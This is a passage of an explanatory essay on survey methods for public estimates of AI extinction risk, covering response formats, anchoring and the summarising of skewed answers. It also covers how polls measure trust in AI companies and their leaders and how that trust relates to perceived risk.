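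In a 2018 experiment, Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested whether a visible scale works better than a text box. They randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults, from a panel drawn from the population register, to one of three formats for eighteen questions about death, flu and heart disease. One group typed a number. Another clicked on a line from 0% to 100%. The third clicked on the same line, and a magnifier then opened to let them place the answer more exactly.

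The answers 0, 50 and 100 made up 31% of responses in the text box but only 5% with either line. Much of that drop occurred because the lines recorded two decimal places, so a click aimed at 50 might register as 50.37. Rounding every answer to a whole number makes the comparison fairer and gives 32% for the text box, 15% for the plain line and 20% for the magnifier.

The extra variety didn't seem to be noise, because answers on the lines correlated with people's health and behaviour at least as well as typed answers did. Respondents with weaker number skills typed the three round answers more often than others did, but that difference nearly disappeared on the lines. Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend the plain line, which respondents also rated slightly better than the magnifier.

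But the recommendation may not apply to extinction. A line from 0% to 100% has an obvious middle, and people use it. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a British study of how to communicate the risk of dying from the disease, many respondents gave an infected person with no risk factors a 5–20% chance of death, which is far too high. The researchers suspected that an average risk "feels like" 50%, or the middle of a slider. Probabilities below 1 in 100 also take up only the first hundredth of the line.

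People differ on which probabilities they consider low or high. In the interviews for *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, members of the public saw their own ten-year risk of breast or colon cancer, and nearly all thought it was low. One was relieved that the figure was at the very bottom of the scale, and another called the number low but then asked whether it was. When the interviewers asked what would count as a high risk, answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%, with 10% the most common, and more than half of the interviewees could not explain their choice. Two people who both think extinction is "a low risk" might therefore answer 0.1% and 15% only because they attach different numbers to the same words.

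One remedy is to enlarge the low end of the scale for everyone. Psychologists have done this by drawing a magnifying glass over the range from 0% to 1%, but critics objected that it pushes people towards low answers. An online survey can avoid this problem by first showing everyone the ordinary scale, then offering an enlarged version only to people who answer between 0% and 1%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite a 2011 study in which this follow-up reduced the number of zeros and made the answers better predictors of attitudes and reported behaviour.

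This two-step question would suit extinction polls, where many people answer 0% or 1%. It can't help respondents who click on 5% to mean "very unlikely", because they never see the enlarged scale.

### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats estimated various risks and argued about them. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

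The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The 5% matches the 100-year median in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the 2018 Mechanical Turk study that compared "go extinct" with "be wiped out". Respondents in both surveys answered in percentages, so the match doesn't show that the estimate would hold up under a different response format.

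The institute then asked the same pool of people a different question. It gave them ten examples of events with known probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2), through being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime), to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of human extinction.

| Who answered, and how | Any extinction by 2100 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 |
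|---|---|---|
| Experts, in the tournament | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, in the tournament | 1% | 0.38% |
| Graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, as "1 in X", with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The median for any extinction fell by a factor of

0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

and the median for AI-caused extinction by a factor of

0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

Multiplying the world's eight billion people by a 2% chance of extinction gives 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million gives about 270. A government that believed the risk was 2% would spend enormous sums on preventing extinction from AI, but if it believed the risk was 1 in 30 million, it might spend more on road safety.

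Comparisons between risks changed much less between the two versions than the absolute levels did. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the percentage version and 50% in the other. If that pattern is general, a poll may be a fair guide to which dangers people consider larger, even when it can't measure how large they consider any of them.

One interpretation is that the lower figures are the public's real opinion, because the examples taught people what small probabilities look like. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave some support to this idea in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours. He recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about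 15%. She apparently used 15% to mean "unlikely". Many respondents who type 2% or 5% may similarly mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

The examples may have anchored respondents as well as taught them. *Anchoring* is the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. Karger's team ran another version of the follow-up without the rarest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger noted that they might be badly calibrated or might only be trying to say that the risk was very low. Either way, their answer depended on where the researchers had ended the list. He didn't say what share of the sample did this, so we can't tell how much of the 600,000-fold drop it explains.

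The "1 in X" format cannot express zero, so someone who thinks extinction is impossible has to make up an enormous X. If X must be a whole number, the format also has no values between 1 in 2 (50%) and 1 in 1 (100%), so a respondent who believes the risk is 70% has no good answer. Whole percentages can express 70% but have no values between 0% and 1%, where the "1 in X" format can express risks as small as the respondent likes.

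Some people also mistake the smaller of two such fractions for the larger. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who wants to report a higher risk could make the same mistake and type a larger X. The guide advises communicators to state a risk in more than one format, and a survey can do this by converting the respondent's answer on the screen: "You entered 1 in 1,000,000, which is 0.0001%. Is that what you meant?"

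### Separating the format from the examples

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the drop. The respondents had also answered the question before, and seeing it again with a list of very rare events may well have led some to infer that the researchers thought their first answer was too high.

Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about the likely cause. One blamed the percentage format, because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, as in election forecasts, and see odds when reading about lotteries. Each format would therefore bring a different range of numbers to mind. Another expected the list of rare events to matter more and proposed giving the same examples in percentages.

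A *two-by-two experiment* could settle this. The pollster varies two things, with two versions of each, and randomly assigns every respondent to one of the four combinations. For AI-caused extinction, the institute's results fill only two of the four cells, and they come from the same pool of people at different times:

| | No examples | List of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | no data |
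| "1 in X" | no data | 1 in 30 million |

Both formats should use examples that describe the same events. In the percentage version, a coin toss becomes 50%, death by lightning about 0.0003%, and the newborn president 0.00001%. Each person should answer only once, which avoids the problem of repetition. With an effect this large, a couple of hundred people in each group would probably be enough.

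Suppose the four medians came out like this:

| Invented results | No examples | List of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

In the top row, the examples alone cut the estimate by a factor of 1,000. In the left column, the format alone cuts it by a factor of 10. If the two effects multiplied, they would cut the estimate by a factor of 10,000, to 1 in a million. The bottom right cell is ten times lower than that, so in this invented case the examples would have a stronger effect when people answer in "1 in X" form. Statisticians call this an *interaction*. The comparison uses ratios because subtracting would hide most of the effect. For example, going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million is a fall of less than 0.1 percentage points.

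The experiment would not show whether any list of examples has the effect or only a list of rare ones. One commenter suggested a list of common events for comparison, from a coin toss and a die roll to the 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. Adding this as a third type of list would make six groups. If the common events raised estimates towards 1 in 100 and the rare ones lowered them, anchoring would be the likely explanation. If both lists led to similar answers, it would seem more likely that people were learning to use the scale.

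None of this would show which answer is right, so Karger suggests testing the methods on rare events with known rates. He tried this informally on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below 1 in a million. After he mentioned that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she moved to 1 in 70,000. He recalled the true figure as about 1 in 50,000. The example improved her estimate by raising it, so examples of rare events don't always lower people's answers.

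Extinction from AI has no base rate, or known frequency in past data, as deaths from stings do. A method that works for risks near 1 in 50,000 could also make people too confident that an unfamiliar risk is equally small. If the real chance of extinction were 5%, showing people a list of rare events, such as being struck by lightning or becoming president, would lead them to estimate too low.

### Do experts show the same effect?

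As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters, and no such test seems to have appeared since. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the 2023 announcement, expected a smaller effect in these groups because most of the experts had well-thought-out views before the tournament and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. A thousandfold reduction would turn the AI experts' 3% into about 1 in 33,000.

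Some results from the tournament suggest that the experts weren't treating 1% as the smallest number available. For extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, 80,000 Hours reports that experts and superforecasters both gave about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. They could evidently use very small numbers when they had data to work from. They had no such data for AI, and a question's format can influence answers most when respondents lack data.

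Argument also did little to change the experts' views on AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for sharing the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. The AI experts' median did fall from 6% to 3% over the tournament, but that is far smaller than a 600,000-fold drop. However, someone whose view withstands argument can still give a different number when the response format changes. A person can consistently believe that extinction is "unlikely but worth worrying about" and express that as 3% on one scale and 1 in 10,000 on another.

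In September 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute listed better ways to elicit low probabilities as one of its five topics for future research. By the time of the interview, Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment on this. After a few hundred people had made forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether that would last. The full results do not appear to be public.

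Critics have stretched the original finding to cover other surveys. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites the 750,000-fold difference as a reason to distrust the wording of a newer survey, in which experts gave a 28% chance to a scenario of slow AI progress. Wording is a fair concern in general, but nobody has shown that changing the format has anything like the same effect on probabilities around 28%, which are in the part of the scale that people use every day.

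### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* compared answer formats for a question about AI in four polls of the American public, with about 570 respondents in all, 500 of them in the largest. Respondents estimated how likely it is that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, causes humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, so their answers were conditional and covered more than extinction. They answered in a text box, on a slider, or with buttons showing ranges such as 5–25%.

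The mean was 24% and the median 11%. People who used the buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. The same effect probably explains why more people choose AI as a cause of extinction when it appears on a list. By the same logic, buttons with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90% would make low answers seem normal.

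Button answers also force the analyst to choose a number for each range. To calculate changes in the average, AI Impacts used roughly the *geometric mean* of each range's two ends, which is the square root of their product. For the 5–25% button that is

√(5 × 25) ≈ 11.2%

The ordinary midpoint would be 15%. A median of 11% is odd because people favour round numbers. If AI Impacts used the same conversion for that median, it may reflect the conversion as much as the respondents' answers.

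After giving their estimate, respondents read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it, and 12 left it unchanged. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

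AI Impacts suspected that the counterarguments were lowering estimates and removed them from the second and fourth polls, where estimates rose overall. In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points, excluding the control argument. With 500 respondents, a gap of that size between the number raising and lowering their estimates would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence that counterarguments lowered estimates is therefore stronger than the evidence that arguments raised them, though it comes from comparing separate polls rather than from random assignment within one.

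As a control, AI Impacts included a text arguing that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It introduced this text, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. The text ranked third from bottom at raising estimates, as a control should, but third from top for being compelling. Either respondents read carelessly or they took "compelling" to mean something other than "a good reason to fear AI". One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

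Sliders added noise of their own. People's answers shifted more in both directions with a slider than with the other formats, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice without remembering the number. A pollster who sees only the slider results could mistake this noise for changes of opinion. The pollster can correct for it by subtracting the shift after the control argument from the shift after each real argument.

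The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. Respondents read that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on human extinction. A reader of the post pointed out that most respondents had started above 5%, so the example may have pulled their estimates down, which would be another case of anchoring. But the 500 respondents were split among eleven arguments, so only about 45 read each one, and AI Impacts calls the polls "small and scrappy". The ranking of the arguments could easily change in a repeat.

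### Summarising lopsided answers

Suppose ten people give these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, in percentages:

0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 50, 50, 100

The answers add up to 222, so the mean is 22.2%. The median is 5%, and four of the ten answered 10% or more.

Three people's answers account for 200 of the 222 points used to calculate the mean, and nobody gave an answer near 22%. The median has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reflect how high the top answers are. If the four highest answers had all been 100%, the mean would have risen to 41.2% but the median would still have been 5%. A median of 5% is therefore compatible with almost half the sample being sure of extinction.

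Threshold figures are easy to understand but sensitive to where the threshold falls, particularly when people round their answers. Here 40% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, and 30% gave one above 10%. A journalist who confuses the two thresholds would misreport the share by 10 percentage points. The "10% or more" figure also counts someone who said 10% the same as someone who said 100%.

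For probabilities that range over many powers of ten, forecasters often prefer the geometric mean, which for ten answers is the tenth root of their product. A single zero makes the product zero whatever the other answers are, so these ten answers have no usable geometric mean. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* excludes zeros from its averages. Doing that here gives 9.4%, but it leaves out the two people who see least risk. Replacing each zero with 0.01% gives 2.4%, and replacing it with 0.0001% gives just under 1%. The result then depends more on the analyst's guess about what "0" meant than on any of the other eight answers.

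The 50s need the same care. If both people who gave that answer meant "I don't know", removing them changes every summary:

| | All ten | Without the two 50s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.2% | 15.25% |
| Median | 5% | 3% |
| Share answering 10% or more | 40% | 25% |

"1 in X" answers are also easy to average incorrectly. If one person says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 1,000,000, averaging the two values of X gives about 1 in 500,000. Converting each answer to a probability before averaging gives the correct result, about 1 in 20.

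Comparisons between groups also depend on whether differences are measured in percentage points or as ratios. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2%. The two groups disagree more about catastrophe in percentage points (10 against 2.6), but more about extinction as a ratio (roughly eightfold against sixfold). Karger recommends using ratios when multiplying a risk by the loss it would cause, and percentage points when a policy aims to keep the risk below a fixed level.

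A published report should include the whole distribution, the median, the mean, the exact question, the response format and any examples that respondents saw. It should also state how many people skipped the question and how the analyst treated zeros and button ranges. For the ten answers above, the essentials fit in two sentences: "The median estimate was 5% and the mean 22%. Two people answered 0%, four answered 1% or 5%, one answered 10%, two answered 50% (we did not ask whether they meant 'don't know') and one answered 100%."

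## Measuring trust in developers and its relation to perceived risk

Trust has no unit of measurement, unlike extinction risk, where an estimate of 50% is ten times as high as one of 5%. A respondent who reports "some" trust in AI companies might mean that the companies' products work, that their executives tell the truth, or that the companies won't cause a disaster. Readers of the results can't tell which unless the question specifies it.

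### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) give a standard definition of trust from management research in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something important, even without any way to monitor or control them. They argue that trust rests largely on judgements of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. *Ability* is competence in a particular area. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. *Integrity* is holding to principles that this person finds acceptable, so most people would think a company that openly put profit above everything lacked integrity, even if it behaved consistently.

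People can distrust a developer for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. One respondent might think a company's engineers are brilliant but its executives would sell a dangerous model anyway. Another might think the executives mean well but nobody knows how to control a system smarter than its makers. Both would tell a pollster they don't trust the company. A law that punished recklessness might reassure the first respondent but would do little for the second.

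The definition also excludes some behaviour that looks like trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with those they distrust when they have no alternative or little to lose. Using a chatbot can be cooperation of this kind. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that Americans dislike AI companies and their leaders, but many use AI regularly, including for questions about health and budgeting. The number of people who use a product is therefore a poor measure of trust in its maker.

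Mayer and colleagues defined trust for people who work together, and their definition fits the public's relationship with AI developers less well. An employee can decide whether to confide in a manager, but nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction. A survey can record what people expect AI developers to do, but it can't really record their willingness to be vulnerable, because they are vulnerable whether or not they are willing.

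### Trust in whom, and to do what?

Trust in the same party can vary greatly from one task to another. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people how much confidence they had in the authorities regulating 33 activities and hazards. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.3 for firefighting and 2.6 for climate change. Some of this gap exists because different bodies handle the two, but a question about "the authorities" in general would not have revealed it.

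Trusting an AI developer to make a working product likewise differs from trusting it to avoid a catastrophe. These invented questions show how far apart the two can be:

| | Making a working product | Avoiding a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can the company make a chatbot that rarely gets facts wrong? | Can it keep control of a system more capable than its own staff? |
| Benevolence | Would it fix a fault that harmed users, even at a loss? | Would it hold back a profitable model that might be dangerous? |
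| Integrity | Is it honest about what its products can't do? | Would it publish the results of a safety test that went badly? |

Users notice when a product fails and can switch to another, so they have some basis for answering questions about a developer's products. They have much less basis for answering questions about catastrophe. Favorable answers about products are weak evidence for favorable answers about catastrophe, and a question that asks only about "trust" lets each respondent decide which kind to answer about.

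Pollsters also have to decide which people or things to ask about. In an online survey of 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023, the non-profit Sentience Institute asked how much respondents trusted different parts of AI systems, such as companies, engineers, governments and training data. The survey supplemented the institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports some trust in the engineers, training data, algorithms and output. Companies averaged 3.42 and governments 3.09, both below the midpoint of 4, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). People apparently distinguish between engineers and the companies that employ them. An August 2026 Euronews headline, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers? Even less trusted*,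 drew a similar distinction between AI and its makers.

### Naming companies

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 US survey seems to be the fullest public comparison of trust in named companies. According to *Appendix B* of the 2019 report on it, respondents said how much confidence they had in organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". Each person saw five organisations picked at random from a list of fifteen, so each organisation got about 600 to 700 answers. The table combines the two favourable answers ("a great deal" and "a fair amount" of confidence) and the two unfavourable ones ("not too much" and "no confidence").

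| Organisation | Favourable | Unfavourable | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech companies | 44% | 43% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| Amazon | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| A non-profit AI research organisation (e.g. OpenAI) | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| Google | 39% | 47% | 13% |
| Apple | 37% | 49% | 14% |
| Facebook | 19% | 68% | 13% |

"Tech companies" scored as high on trust as Microsoft and higher than every other company on the list. The five named companies averaged 36%, eight points below "tech companies" as a category. People may think of a favourite company when they read "tech companies", or they may recall specific grievances only when they see a name. Either way, a pollster can't estimate trust in a particular company from trust in "AI companies", since the named companies were up to 25 points apart. Facebook's low score probably had more to do with its handling of personal data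 than with its work on AI.

The figures for OpenAI and Google look the same until one considers the people who didn't know. Among respondents with an opinion, 52% had confidence in the non-profit and 45% in Google:

39.6 / (39.6 + 37.2) ≈ 0.52

39.3 / (39.3 + 47.5) ≈ 0.45

The questionnaire's wording also favored OpenAI. Respondents who moved the mouse over the item read that OpenAI was a non-profit that "seeks to develop safe AI", while the companies had no such description. The 40% is a poor baseline for trust in OpenAI today because of that text and because OpenAI was then a little-known research group.

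The same survey asked about confidence in organisations to *manage* the development and use of AI. Google and Microsoft each scored about six points lower on managing AI than on developing it. Chance alone could produce a difference of about five points between two samples of this size, or slightly more after weighting. The drop is therefore suggestive at best, though its direction is what one would expect if people trust companies more to build things than to restrain themselves.

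Naming a lesser-known company creates a further problem, because some respondents will rate it without having heard of it. The AIMS supplement shows one way to detect this. Alongside questions about whether respondents had heard of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, it included decoys such as "Talos Systems" and "Amari". Suppose 35% of people say they have heard of a real company and 15% say the same of a decoy. If 15% of those who don't know the real company also claim to have heard of it, true awareness is about 24%:

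(0.35 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.24

The pollster could then report trust separately for people who recognise the company, or at least warn that many of the ratings come from people who don't.

### Asking about leaders

Recent polls more often ask about the people who run AI companies. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how much trust they had in the leaders of AI companies. Of the respondents, 3% said a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none.

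Trust may well have fallen since 2018, when 44% had confidence in tech companies, compared with the 24% who had at least some trust in Quinnipiac's poll. But these figures can't show that it nearly halved, because the two questions differ in almost every respect. The 2018 question was about companies, while Quinnipiac's was about their leaders, and only one specified a task. In addition, 12% of respondents in 2018 said they didn't know, while at most 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Unfavourable answers rose by 31 points, and 12 of those would disappear if everyone who didn't know in 2018 had answered unfavourably instead.

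Quinnipiac's results also show that trusting the leaders doesn't mean wanting to leave them alone. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Since 24% had at least some trust in the leaders, the two groups must overlap by at least 10% of the public:

24 + 86 − 100 = 10

At least four in ten of those who trust the leaders therefore want someone to check on them. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust concerns people who can't be monitored or controlled, so some of this reported trust may not meet it.

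YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026) is worded so that respondents can consider everything they know about these people, including their politics and wealth. The phrase "in general" suits a poll about reputation, but for a poll about extinction risk, it would be better to ask whether the leaders would delay a dangerous model.

Naming individual leaders makes the answers even more dependent on their reputations. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports on a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of Americans aged 18 to 34, though the headline doesn't mention the age range. More than three in four didn't trust Dario Amodei of Anthropic to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Respondents could also judge Zuckerberg on his two decades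 running Facebook, while Amodei is far less famous. If they could only say whether they trusted Amodei or not, those who had never heard of him would probably have said no, so some of the measured distrust would reflect his obscurity rather than a bad reputation.

### Turning three questions into one score

A single trust question is short and its result is easy to understand, but it can't cover ability, benevolence and integrity. Researchers therefore often combine the answers to several questions into one score, called a *scale*, which also averages out some of the noise in each answer.

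Bullock and colleagues built their scale of trust in the AI industry from three items in the AIMS supplement:

- how far respondents trusted "companies" as a part of AI systems, on a slider from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much)
- whether they trusted the creators of large language models, such as OpenAI, to put safety over profits (no, not sure or yes)
- whether they trusted the creators of an AI to be able to control all its current and future versions (no, not sure or yes)

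To put the answers on the same range as the slider, the researchers counted "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. They then averaged the three items. A respondent who puts the slider at 3, says "no" to the question about profits and is not sure about control scores

(3 + 1 + 4) / 3 ≈ 2.67

Counting "not sure" as 4 treats it as moderate trust, but the respondent might just have no idea. If the researchers had left out that answer and averaged the other two, the same person would have scored 2. Because 29% of the sample was unsure about profits and 27% about control, the choice affects many scores.

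People with different views can also get the same average score. A respondent who puts the slider at 4, believes that developers put safety first (7) and doubts that they can control AI (1) averages 4. So does someone who puts the slider at 4 and is unsure about everything else. Integrity has no item of its own, though the question about profits touches on it. The question about control sets a very high standard. A respondent could consider a company's engineers the best in the world and still doubt that they can control every future version of their AI.

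Publishing the answers to each item avoids some of these problems, but it helps to publish all of the answers. Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* leads with the 23% of US adults who trust AI companies to put safety over profits. Another 49% said no and 29% weren't sure. A reader who saw only the first figure could easily infer that the other 77% distrust the companies.

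Readers should also check that published averages agree with each other. The preprint by Bullock and colleagues gives averages of 3.42 for companies, 3.19 for safety over profits and 4.84 for control. Those would make the scale's average

(3.42 + 3.19 + 4.84) / 3 ≈ 3.82

but the preprint gives 3.34. To produce 3.34, the control item would have to average about 3.41. The 4.84 and its standard deviation of 2.47 also appear beside a question about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, where they do fit the average of the scale. Somebody seems to have copied that row into the wrong place.

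The percentages support this explanation. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that 27% answered yes on control, 27% weren't sure and 26% answered no. These add up to only 80%, so the last figure is probably a misprint for 46%. With that correction, the average is

0.27 × 7 + 0.27 × 4 + 0.46 × 1 = 3.43

which is very close to the 3.41 that the scale requires. The raw data are public, so anyone who needs the exact figure should calculate it from those and not use the 4.84.

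### What a reliability of 0.76 means

Researchers usually check a scale with *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how closely the answers to its items go together. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and the industry-trust scale scored 0.76. For three items with similar spreads, alpha depends on *r*, the average correlation between pairs of items:

α = 3r / (1 + 2r)

An alpha of 0.76 implies an *r* of about 0.51, which is also roughly the reliability to expect from a single item. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of answers have no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means that one predicts the other perfectly.)

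The difference matters because random error in the answers makes correlations look weaker than they are. In the AIMS supplement, trust in the industry had a correlation of −0.39 with perceived risk. If the researchers had used just one typical item from the scale, they could have expected a correlation of about

−0.39 × √(0.51 / 0.76) ≈ −0.32

But a high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures the right thing. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government with one question about trust and two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. That scale correlated with perceived risk at only −0.12, while the trust question alone correlated at −0.31. If the extra questions had only reduced random error, the correlation would have been stronger. It was weaker because believing that governments *can* regulate AI differs from trusting them. A pollster may do better with one clear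 question about trust than with a scale that mixes trust with something else.

It's also unclear how much a survey gains by separating ability from benevolence. Pauer and colleagues asked people separately how much confidence they had in the authorities and how motivated they thought the authorities were to prevent harm. They note that earlier studies found the two kinds of trust so strongly correlated that they predicted views of risk almost equally well. That research concerned familiar hazards. The two might be less strongly correlated for AI, where some well-informed critics say that developers mean well but can't control what they are building.

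### People who trust developers see less risk

The correlation of −0.39 means that people who trust AI companies more tend to think AI less dangerous. It's a moderate relationship. Consider someone whose trust in the industry is one standard deviation above average, at about 5.2 on the 7-point scale. One would expect this person's perceived risk to be

0.39 × 1.62 ≈ 0.63

points below average, where 1.62 is the standard deviation of perceived risk. That puts them at 3.9, compared with an average of 4.6. Trust accounts for about 15% of the variation in perceived risk (0.39² ≈ 0.15), so plenty of people trust the companies and fear AI, or do neither.

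"Perceived risk" is also much broader than an extinction estimate. Bullock and colleagues averaged people's agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the US and future generations. Someone who worries about losing a job to AI but considers extinction absurd could get a fairly high score. The correlation therefore doesn't show how closely trust is related to the probability people assign to extinction. Quinnipiac's published totals don't show this either, although the same poll asked about a threat to human survival.

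Acquiescence probably makes the negative correlation between trust in AI developers and perceived risk look weaker than it is, because people who tend to agree with any statement will agree both that AI is harmful and that they trust its developers.

Bullock and colleagues then tested whether trust predicted support for regulation. They used *regression*, which estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while holding others constant. The two outcomes were support for slowing down AI development and support for bans, such as a ban on AI smarter than humans. The model controlled for demographic traits, exposure to AI, and trust in government and in AI technologies. The researchers ran it without perceived risk and then with it. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in trust in the industry.

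| Outcome | Without perceived risk | With perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Support for slowing AI development | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Support for bans | −0.11 | 0.05 (not statistically significant) |

The figure for slowing development fell by about half, and the one for bans all but vanished. Meanwhile, perceived risk was a strong predictor, at 0.49 for slowing development and 0.59 for bans. The coefficients imply that, other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in trust goes with a fall of about 0.27 in perceived risk. For bans, the calculation is

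0.05 + 0.59 × (−0.27) ≈ −0.11

and the figures for slowing development imply nearly the same fall.

Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may reduce support for bans mostly by lowering perceived risk. But the regression would look the same if fear of AI made people both distrust its makers and want to ban it, or if some third factor made people trusting, unafraid and relaxed about regulation. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't test what causes what.

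### Does trust make people feel safer?

Psychologists argued for years about how trust relates to perceived risk in the case of genetically modified food. Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that trust comes first, because people can't assess gene technology themselves and so rely on how much they trust the institutions that use it. In his model, trust makes the benefits look larger and the risks smaller, and people accept or reject the technology accordingly. He tested the model on 1,001 Swiss adults with *structural equation modelling*, which checks whether a proposed set of causes and effects could produce the correlations in the data, and it fitted very well.

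A good fit shows that the explanation is possible, but other explanations may fit just as well. Suppose that people have a general attitude towards AI, which might come from optimism or from how they feel about technology. If this attitude has a correlation of 0.6 with trust and −0.65 with perceived risk, then it produces a correlation between the two of

0.6 × (−0.65) = −0.39

which is the figure in the AIMS supplement, even if trust has no effect on perceived risk at all. One detail in Siegrist's own results also shows that trust can't be the whole story. Women trusted the institutions more than men did, but they saw less benefit in gene technology and were less willing to accept it.

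Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, compared the two explanations using three datasets on the British public's views of genetically modified food. They concluded that trust reflected how acceptable people found the food, rather than causing them to accept it. People's general feelings about the food accounted for much of the relationship between trust, risk, benefit and acceptability. However, the study concerned trust in regulators, and people might judge a company that profits from a technology differently.

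*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, 2003) reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers measured the attitudes of 1,405 consumers in four European countries to genetically modified food, then gave them information about genetically modified beer or yoghurt and attributed it to an industry association, a consumer organisation or the government. The source made very little difference to how far the information persuaded people, whereas trusted sources should have been more persuasive if trust drives attitudes. Instead, people's existing attitudes to genetically modified food seemed to determine how far they trusted the source.

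This experiment is better evidence than a survey, but it has two weaknesses. The information had little effect on attitudes whoever it came from, so the experiment can't show much about why people change their minds. The researchers also varied the source of a message rather than how much people trust a company to behave safely.

Two decades after his original study, Siegrist reviewed the research in *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021) and concluded that most of it consisted of surveys that provide little evidence about causation. He found that the importance of trust varies between hazards and groups of people, and called for experiments to test whether trust shapes attitudes or follows from them.

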